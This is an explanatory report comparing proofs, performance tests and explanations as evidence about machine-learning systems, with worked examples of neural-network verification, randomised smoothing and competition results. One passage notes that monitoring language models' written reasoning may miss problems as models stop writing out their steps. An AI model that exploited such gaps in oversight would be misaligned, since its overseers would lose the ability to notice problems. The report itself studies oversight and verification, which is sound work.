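# Proofs, performance tests and explanations: three ways to make a machine-learning system's behaviour understood

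## Three kinds of evidence about what a learned system does

Conventional programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, but machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from examples. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses, and carmakers use them to steer cars. Because nobody wrote the rules, people who rely on such a system or are responsible for it cannot look them up and need another way to learn how it behaves. They can use three kinds of evidence: a mathematical proof can establish that the system has some property, measurements can show how well it performs, and an explanation can set out why it produced a particular output.

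The developer is the party that owns the model, and the assessor is the party that has to judge it, such as a regulator, a customer or a court's expert. Developers often want to keep a model secret, so an assessor may have to judge it without ever seeing it.

### How training sets a model's weights

Most current systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as layers of small calculating units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron typically takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by one of its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Weights are the learned numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. In a network that scores loan applications, the first layer receives income, debts and payment history as numbers, and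 the last layer produces the estimated chance that the applicant will repay.

Training sets the weights, which start out random and produce worthless outputs. The training program runs a past application through the network, compares the output with what the borrower did, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing a weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. It repeats this over the examples, often many times, until the predictions are good. Nobody decides what any single weight is for, and the procedure doesn't require the final weights to make sense to a person.

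General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, go through more stages. Developers train them on large collections of text and images, then train them further, for example by rewarding good answers, and then build a product around them with filters, web access and other software. An assessor has to know which stage the evidence is about, because a finding about the model alone may not hold for the product. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT was a system that combined several models with a chat interface and content processing.

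### Why reading the weights does not settle the matter

Someone can see every number in a network and still be unable to predict what it will do. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a 1999 remark by Rodvold that inspecting a network's weights and connections "yields little explicit information to enlighten developers" about why the network produced a particular result.

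Even very small networks can be hard to understand fully, as *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows with a set of models from the Alignment Research Center. Some of these models only find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. The largest model that the centre's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have not managed to fully understand the next one on which they spent serious effort, which has 432 weights: 16 carry the input to the network's 16 neurons, 256 connect those neurons to one another, and 160 lead to the ten possible answers.

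By Hilton's strict standard, an explanation has to predict the model's accuracy by deduction from its structure, without running the model on examples and counting the right answers. Even a looser goal is out of reach for now. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to produce a deductive estimate for the 432-weight model that was as precise as random sampling using the same amount of computation. Testing therefore still works better than reasoning from the weights, even for a network small enough to print on one page.

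In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Much of the earlier pessimism about understanding networks came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata traces many such cases to ordinary design faults. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After routine design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged, they could make sense of 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds up, knowing what each neuron responds to is still some way from knowing what the whole network will do with an input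 it has never received.

Two research teams have adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from full reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team moved from the same long-term aim towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

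In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes two reasons people call a model a "black box". An observer may be unable to access the model's internals, or may have access but find them too complex to interpret. A developer can give an observer access by sharing the weights, but that doesn't make the model any less complex.

The terms "black-box access" and "white-box access" describe only how much of a model is kept secret. An assessor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An assessor with white-box access can inspect the weights, and can therefore also run the model privately and record every intermediate value. This extra access is useful even when nobody can interpret the numbers directly. Lindsey's team worries that black-box monitoring of language models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer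 problems as models solve more tasks without writing down the steps. Inspecting the internal values may then be the only way to notice those problems.

### A proof, a safety record and a refused loan

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard comparison of the three kinds of evidence, which it calls "theoretical guarantees", "empirical evidence" and "explanation". A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote the paper.

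A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a precisely stated property, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. The group's everyday example is encryption, which people trust because of proofs. Bank customers don't ask why the software scrambled a message in a particular way, or for statistics on how many messages stayed secret. These proofs are usually conditional, showing that breaking the scheme would be as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Similarly, a lottery's organisers can show that the draw followed a fair process, although no one could give a meaningful reason why a particular number came up.

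Performance evidence consists of measurements of what a system does on a sample of cases, such as error rates or differences between groups. For example, if an automatic landing system for aircraft has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, that record can justify its use, and passengers do not need an explanation of any particular landing. A diagnostic tool that lowers mortality would earn trust in the same way.

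An explanation is an account, in terms a person can follow, of how particular inputs led to a particular output. A bank refuses a loan, and the applicant wants to know why. For one person the reason may be payment history and for another insufficient income, so a general description of the model would not do. Doshi-Velez and colleagues require an explanation to answer at least one of these questions:

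- What were the main factors in the decision? A court may want to confirm that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps where a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, as race did in American college admissions when the group wrote.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same? A bank may properly let income decide a loan, but it should not give income more weight for one applicant than for another in the same position.

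A credit model shows how little the three kinds of evidence overlap. An assessor might ask whether a higher income, with everything else equal, could ever turn an approval into a refusal. Only a proof, or an exhaustive check that amounts to one, can rule this out, because the question covers every possible input. If the model takes 20 facts about an applicant, each with ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ possible applications, and a million tests would cover one in a hundred trillion of them. A single example of such a refusal, however, would be enough to show that it can happen.

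The assessor might also ask how often approved borrowers default, or how approval rates differ between men and women. These questions are about frequency, so the proof about income doesn't answer them. Finally, an applicant who has been refused wants to know why their own application was turned down, which they can't learn from either the proof or the default rate.

A proof can also concern a probability. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, separates worst-case guarantees, which hold even in the most extreme circumstances, from probabilistic ones. A probabilistic guarantee may look like an error rate, but it is proved from stated assumptions, while an error rate comes from counting errors. The workshop's participants held that testing cannot supply either kind of formal guarantee, but that critical systems still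 need testing.

### Which situations suit which evidence

The table below sets out the comparison that Doshi-Velez and colleagues drew, with the reasons they gave in their text.

| Evidence | Question | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | Does this hold for every input? | Problems where people can state both the problem and the solution in full mathematical form | Anything they cannot formalise well enough, which is most cases |
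| Performance evidence | How often? | Outcomes that people can define completely and count, where they can wait for some harm to occur | Aims that nobody can fully state in advance; blame for one decision |
| Explanation | Why this case? | Incompletely specified problems, with unclear aims and possibly faulty inputs | Low-risk decisions that do not repay the cost; disputes over a factor that nobody recorded |

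The group regarded a proof as the gold standard where one is available, but the claim to be proved must first be stated mathematically. This can be done for "the software follows this agreed procedure for counting votes", but doing it for "the software treats applicants fairly" requires somebody to decide what fairness means in numbers, and people disagree about that.

Language models now help to write proofs, but this has done little to extend what can be proved. In *AutoAssumption* (2026), a language model breaks an algorithm down into assumptions and the proof-checking program Lean checks the resulting proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof matches the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the field means by it. *AutoAssumption* also shows a limit of proof. One can prove that a memory-management algorithm uses less memory, but only a benchmark,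 a standard set of test questions, can measure the quality of a language model's answers, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such limits. A proof is stronger than testing alone for the properties it covers, and because it has to state its assumptions, an assessor can at least see which properties it doesn't cover.

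Measurement requires less, since only the outcomes need a precise definition. One can count crashes without formalising good flying. But a safety record takes time to build, and because it comes from real landings, some of the harm one hoped to avoid will occur along the way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore pair statistics with strict liability, the legal rule that makes a party pay for an injury however careful it was. Under that rule a manufacturer's reasons are irrelevant, so a count of injuries is nearly all the evidence anyone needs.

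An error count is not enough when blame depends on how someone reached a decision. For example, a credit model might wrongly refuse 3 in every 100 applicants who would have repaid. That may be a better record than the bank's loan officers ever had, but a refused applicant cannot tell from it whether their own refusal was a mistake.

Explanations of individual decisions have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a pattern across many decisions. Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women with the same finances. Each woman it turns down may receive a plausible reason, such as a late payment or a short employment record, and the disparity will appear only in the totals. Under American law, statistics showing that a process in jury selection, employment or housing disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain.

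Explanation is most useful when people cannot list every possible mistake in advance. Doshi-Velez and colleagues imagine a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. No hospital would think to write a rule against this, but anyone who heard the reason would know it was a bad one. *Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test pictures, but might have been doing so by detecting snow in the background. A person who saw which part of the picture mattered would have known not to trust the classifier elsewhere.

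The original table's poor uses for explanation include situations where other forms of accountability are not possible. This looks like a slip, because one would expect explanation to be most needed there, and the group writes a few lines earlier that it might then be the only tool available. The text gives better reasons for caution. Explanation takes engineering effort, which burdens small companies most, and few people need a toaster to explain its decisions. A requirement to explain can also lead a developer to discard a more accurate model because nobody can reduce it to factors that people understand.

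Explanation needs planning too. A doctor who gave no reasons for a decision can usually supply them later if a patient sues, but a system cannot do so if it has deleted its inputs. If a dispute concerns an applicant's age and nobody recorded ages, there may be no way to find out whether another input acted as a proxy for age.

### Transparency, and who benefits from it

Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote about accountability, which is a narrower concern than an assessor's. They argue that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect an error. These conditions fit a complaint fairly well, but an assessor who examines a model before its release has no injured party and perhaps no suspected error, and will usually rely more on proofs and measurements.

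They also distinguished explanation from transparency. In their view, a person can learn that income decided a loan without tracing the bits in a model, just as a person can follow a judge's reasons without tracing the signals in the judge's neurons, so a developer could explain a decision without exposing the model's internals. Other writers define transparency differently. For Mittelstadt, it concerns how people designed, tested and govern a system, rather than how the system works. Weller applies the word to almost any information that helps someone understand a system, including explanations. In this report, transparency means that the developer lets an outsider see the weights, the code, the training data, or the records of how it built and tested the model. A developer can offer explanations with or without this disclosure.

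Weller's main point, that different people want openness for different reasons, holds under any of these definitions. The engineers who build a system want to find its faults. Users want to predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, and the public wants to know its strengths and limits before getting used to it. Someone refused credit wants grounds to challenge the decision. An investigator wants a detailed record after a crash, and a safety body wants something it can monitor and test. Weller considers all six good for society as long as the information is faithful, meaning it conveys a true understanding and hides nothing important. Two further uses mainly benefit the company that deploys the system: making users comfortable enough to stay, and steering them towards some action, such as a purchase.

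In those last two cases, the explanation benefits someone other than its audience, and Weller illustrates the danger with a psychology experiment. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. Sixty per cent of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94 per cent when they said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent when they said they had to make copies, which is no reason to go first. The favour was small, and people who have been refused a loan would presumably examine an explanation more carefully. Still, a company could use an empty explanation to soothe its customers, or choose from many true explanations the one that suits it best.

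Honest disclosure can also do harm. People who know a scoring rule in detail can game it, and publishing training data may expose the people whose records it contains. Weller also borrows an example from road traffic, Braess' paradox, in which true information leaves everyone worse off. Six cars travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the delay is ten times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. The cars split three and three, and each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 units of time. Then all the drivers learn of a short road that links the two narrow stretches, with a delay of 10 plus the number of cars. Some switch to it, until two cars use each of the three possible paths. Each narrow stretch now carries four cars, and every trip takes 92 units, which is 40 + 52 on the old routes and 40 + 12 + 40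 on the new one. No driver can save time by switching back alone. The example shows that accurate information can hurt, but how often disclosing a scoring model would have a similar effect is an open question.

Having to explain decisions can also change them. Weller cites research finding that American pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds. One proposed reason is that pension-fund managers had to explain their strategies to clients, so they did what a competent manager would be expected to do, even when their private information favoured a different choice. Doshi-Velez and colleagues feared that people who work with AI systems may similarly pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend in court.

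Weller concludes that transparency is often a means to another goal, such as safety, and that people should not mistake it for the goal itself. If a self-driving car passes tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to let it drive before anyone fully understands it. This argument supports performance evidence where outcomes are easy to count. It is weaker for a credit model, because wrongful refusals are less visible than crashes and may go uncounted.

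### Why owners resist disclosure

Developers have several reasons to keep a model closed, some of them good. The most obvious is money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who obtains the weights has most of the result. Even black-box access helps competitors, who can train a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one's answers. Weller adds that developers would have less incentive to create anything worth publishing if they had to publish all their code and data. People gaming the system and the privacy of people in the training data are also real concerns, though a company can use them as excuses to avoid scrutiny. Trade secret law supports many refusals to disclose.

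The same report says that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets, but that they make it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study these systems.

A recent case shows how much evidence can be withheld from readers even when a developer cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what the outside evaluation group found when Anthropic let it examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated purpose of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important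 evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust METR for much of the evidence behind them.

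## Proving a property of a trained network

To prove a property of a neural network, an assessor, or a developer who wants to convince one, first writes a specification, which is an exact statement of the property. They then run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it times out. Most verifiers work through the network's arithmetic, so whoever runs one needs the network's weights.

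### Writing the specification

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten specifications for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

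One specification required a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. The researchers had to define "near" and "from the left" precisely, as ranges of distances and angles. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the specification also covers the infinitely many encounters that lie between those.

Some properties involve two runs of a network. For example, checking whether a higher income could ever turn a loan approval into a refusal means comparing two applications that differ only in income. The specification then has to contain two copies of the network, one for each application. Katz and colleagues used the same construction to check whether a small change to any input at all could shift the outputs by more than a set amount. The second copy doubles the number of units, and they could finish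 such proofs only on small networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 + h2

The specification lets each input lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and requires that y ≤ 0.3.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries ranges instead of single numbers through the network. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The unit turns negative values into zero, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The expression x1 + x2 − 1 also runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2 as well. Their sum y is therefore at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y ≤ 0.3.

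The bound is loose because h1 and h2 cannot both reach their maximum at the same time. For h1 to be 0.2, x2 must be 0.4, and for h2 to be 0.2, x2 must be 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

Splitting the problem into cases repairs this. A unit is active when the expression inside it is positive, and it then passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of both units is fixed, y is an ordinary linear formula:

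| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.2 |
| active | active | 2·x1 − 1 | 0.2 |

The four cases cover every permitted input, and y is at most 0.2 in each, so the property holds. No tighter bound is possible, because the inputs 0.6 and 0.4 give exactly 0.2.

Carrying limits from layer to layer is called bound propagation. Branch-and-bound combines it with splitting, but splits only where the limits are too loose. Here it would start from the failed bound of 0.4 and split on h1. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 0.2, so that branch needs no further splitting. Only the branch with h1 active needs a second split, so the verifier checks three cases instead of four. On a large network, whether the proof finishes depends on skipping cases in this way.

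Better bounds reduce the splitting further. When the value z inside a unit runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the unit's output never rises above the straight line z/2 + 0.1. Applying this bound to both units gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1 + (x1 + x2 − 1)/2 + 0.1, which simplifies to x1 − 0.3. The x2 terms cancel because both bounds are written in terms of the same inputs. Since x1 is at most 0.6, y is at most 0.3, which is exactly the specified limit, so the property is proved without splitting. If the specification had required y ≤ 0.25, the verifier would still have had to split.

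### Reading the answer

If the specification had required y ≤ 0.15, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4. Anyone with access to the network can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to confirm, and verifiers sometimes report false properties as proved.

After a timeout or a failed bound like the 0.4 above, the property may still be true, and a better method or more time might prove it. The output can also be misleading, because many verifiers search for an input that satisfies the negation of the property. They print "unsat" when they have proved the property and "sat" when they have found a counterexample.

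### Why the number of cases explodes

Engineers call a unit like h1 a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Two of them produce up to four cases, ten produce up to 1,024, and n produce up to 2ⁿ. Each ACAS Xu network has 300, which makes up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

A cleverer algorithm could avoid most of these cases on many networks, but probably not on all of them. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, and a fast method for finding them would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

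The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables, or their opposites, at least one of which must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a clause: 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) equals 1 if any of the three values is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds these results for all n clauses, and the sum reaches n only when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n can therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution. A real network's inputs can also be fractions, so the full proof adds units that keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1.

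This result concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to verify are often easier. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. The bounds on the variables tighten during the search, and after splits on about 10 per cent of the units, they often determined which case applied to each of the rest.

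One ACAS Xu property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when another aircraft was distant and much slower. The lowest score marks the best advice. Reluplex proved the property for 41 networks in about four and a half days in total, with about 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four.

Reluplex also found counterexamples. One network was supposed to follow a weak left turn with the same advice or "clear of conflict" when the two aircraft were far apart in height, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy with the lookup table, and the researchers said that retraining would address it. Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but because the networks have a strong bias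 towards repeating their previous advice, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, which meant that the specification was at fault.

The team also tested local robustness, now one of the most commonly studied properties. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same answer as for x whenever each number in the input is within δ of the corresponding number in x. Reluplex tested five arbitrary points. At one of them, it found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds. It took about ten minutes to prove robustness there for δ = 0.025, and that proof covers only inputs within 0.025 of that point.

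### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. An annual competition has compared them since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned ten points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

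The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 instances (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds like the ones above and runs on graphics processors. It also won the year before, when the regular track had 16 benchmarks, or sets of instances, instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026, settling 3,108 instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

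The ACAS Xu networks show the progress since 2017. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The table gives a selection of the regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice is right in stated encounters | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
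| SafeNLP | Rewordings of a sentence keep its class | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| NN4Sys | Predictions in databases and video streaming stay within error limits, or rise with the input | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| ml4acopf | Predicted settings for a power grid break its limits by no more than a tolerance | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pixel changes leave an image's class unchanged | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
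| Traffic signs | The same, for road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | The same, for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | The same, for large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The smallest networks in the competition, with about a hundred parameters, encode 3-SAT problems whose answers the organisers already know. VGGNet16 is the largest, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change, which makes them easier to verify than the network's size suggests. The number of inputs that vary and the operations inside the network can affect the difficulty more than the parameter count does.

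Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, illustrate this. They contain operations that cannot be split into a few linear pieces, so a verifier cannot reduce them to cases as simple as those of the worked network. The vision-transformer benchmark uses models deliberately shrunk to about 70,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that reported false proofs. Another benchmark includes transformers with at least 500,000 parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

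The 94 per cent comes from the competition's benchmarks, so an assessor cannot take it as the chance of settling a question about their own network. Competitors and other researchers propose the benchmarks, and the regular track includes only those that at least half of the competing teams vote for. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24. SafeNLP, whose networks are tiny, supplies almost a third of all instances, and without it the leading tool's share falls to 91 per cent.

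The selection of test instances can also make the results look worse. Before the competition, researchers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers they had trained to be provably robust. They tested 10,000 images per classifier for up to 1,000 seconds each, and only 5 per cent of the runs timed out. They then picked 60 instances for the competition, favouring slow ones, and the same tool settled 38 of them.

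### Guarantees that rest partly on sampling

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around the network, which avoids the need to analyse the network's internals. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

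Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the network gives its most common answer with probability pA, and it gives the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change to the image shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

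The reasoning is simplest with two classes. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network's answers on them can't differ much. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. A shift of length r then lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). That probability falls to one half when r = 1.28σ, which is again 0.64.

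The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound that pA very probably exceeds. They took pB to be one minus that bound. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies give the guessed answer, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure gives no certificate. They set the chance of a wrong certificate at no more than 0.1 per cent, so an assessor who collects 1,000 certificates should allow for about one being wrong.

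Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies agree. On 2019 hardware, the procedure took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version that calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network and certifies nearly ten times faster.

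The formula holds for any classifier, so in principle an assessor can use smoothing with only black-box access. In practice the developer has to train the network on noisy images, or it will classify the noisy copies badly. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that version but deploys the original network has proved nothing about the product. The smoothed version also sometimes gives no answer, and making this rarer takes more computation. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, it gave no answer for 12 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and with 10,000 copies this fell to 1 per cent.

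The certified changes are small. A change of length 1 could move one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each out of 255. At that length, the best smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 37 per cent of the photographs.

### Designing a network so that the proof is easy

Developers can also avoid sampling by limiting how strongly a network reacts to its inputs. If changing the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K·d, then K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network.

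In the worked network, this can replace splitting. The first layer stretches any change by a factor of √2, the ReLUs never stretch it, and the last step stretches it by at most √2, so K = 2. At the centre of the permitted inputs, where both inputs equal 0.5, y is 0. The corners are the farthest points from the centre, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141, so y is at most 2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.28, which is below 0.3.

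In most networks the product over many layers is far too large to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept it at 1 by restricting the weights to matrices that preserve distances, and trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier designs of this type had fewer than 32 million. LipNeXt's certificates need no sampling and carry no 0.1 per cent risk, but the best model gave correct, certified answers for only 22.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs at length 1.

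### Why language models remain out of reach

These methods cover inputs that differ slightly from a known one. Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed pixel, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access may have to try all of them, and that a proof becomes practical only if a compact rule describes the permitted inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers have no adequate mathematical description of which changes to a text preserve its meaning. It still expects single properties to become provable, even for models with billions of parameters.

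The SafeNLP benchmark illustrates what people can currently prove about systems that process language. It starts with sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot, and rewordings with the same meaning. A language model turns each one into 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box around those numbers. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

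## What a proof leaves uncovered

As with the rewording that falls outside SafeNLP's box, a correct proof often covers less than a reader might assume. A proof can also rest on false assumptions about the system's environment, the running program can differ from the mathematics in the proof, and the verifier can have a bug. The verifier prints the same "unsat" in all these cases, so an assessor has to check for each fault separately.

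### Proving the wrong property

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A verifier helps only with verification. Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to see pedestrians, and it proves that no small pixel change alters the label its network gives an image. A network that labels every image "empty road" also has this property, and even a better network can be provably robust around a photograph it gets wrong.

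The verification competition of 2026 included an object-detection benchmark that comes closer to what the carmaker wants. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network must keep identifying the right object in at least one of its detections while the image changes slightly. But the specification allows the network to report other objects that are not there, and a car might brake for them. Another benchmark, meant for indoor robots, requires a classifier to give the same answer when the camera moves, but only for tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

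Sometimes nobody can write down the intended property. In one benchmark, a network draws a picture of a car at a chosen distance. No formula over pixels defines "a car 20 metres away", so the specification uses a second network to estimate the distance from the picture. A proof then shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about the distance.

A proof about the credit model has the same weakness. Suppose a verifier proves that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. An approved applicant moves to a better-paid job, applies again and is refused, because the model penalises a short time with one employer. The proof is still correct, since it compares applications that differ only in income, but in real life a higher income often comes with other changes.

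An assessor can look for this gap before reading any proof by trying to satisfy the specification with a useless system, such as the one that always answers "empty road". It also helps to express the permitted changes in millimetres or pounds, and to show borderline cases to people the decisions will affect. A successful proof gives nobody a reason to re-examine the specification, but a counterexample can expose a bad one. This happened with the aircraft networks, when the researchers decided that the "wrong" advice was acceptable.

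### False assumptions about the surroundings

Many useful properties concern what happens after the network produces its output. Whether a car avoids a collision depends on its brakes, the road and other drivers, so a proof that it will needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings behave. One competition benchmark is about keeping a small drone stable. Its world model is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof covers that approximation and not the real drone.

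*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how such an assumption can fail. A delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relies on the model will approve the route. Delgrange wants verifiers to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there.

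An assumption can also become false after the proof is finished. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The paper raises this as a problem for road tests, but such a change would equally undermine a proof that relied on a model of how people drive.

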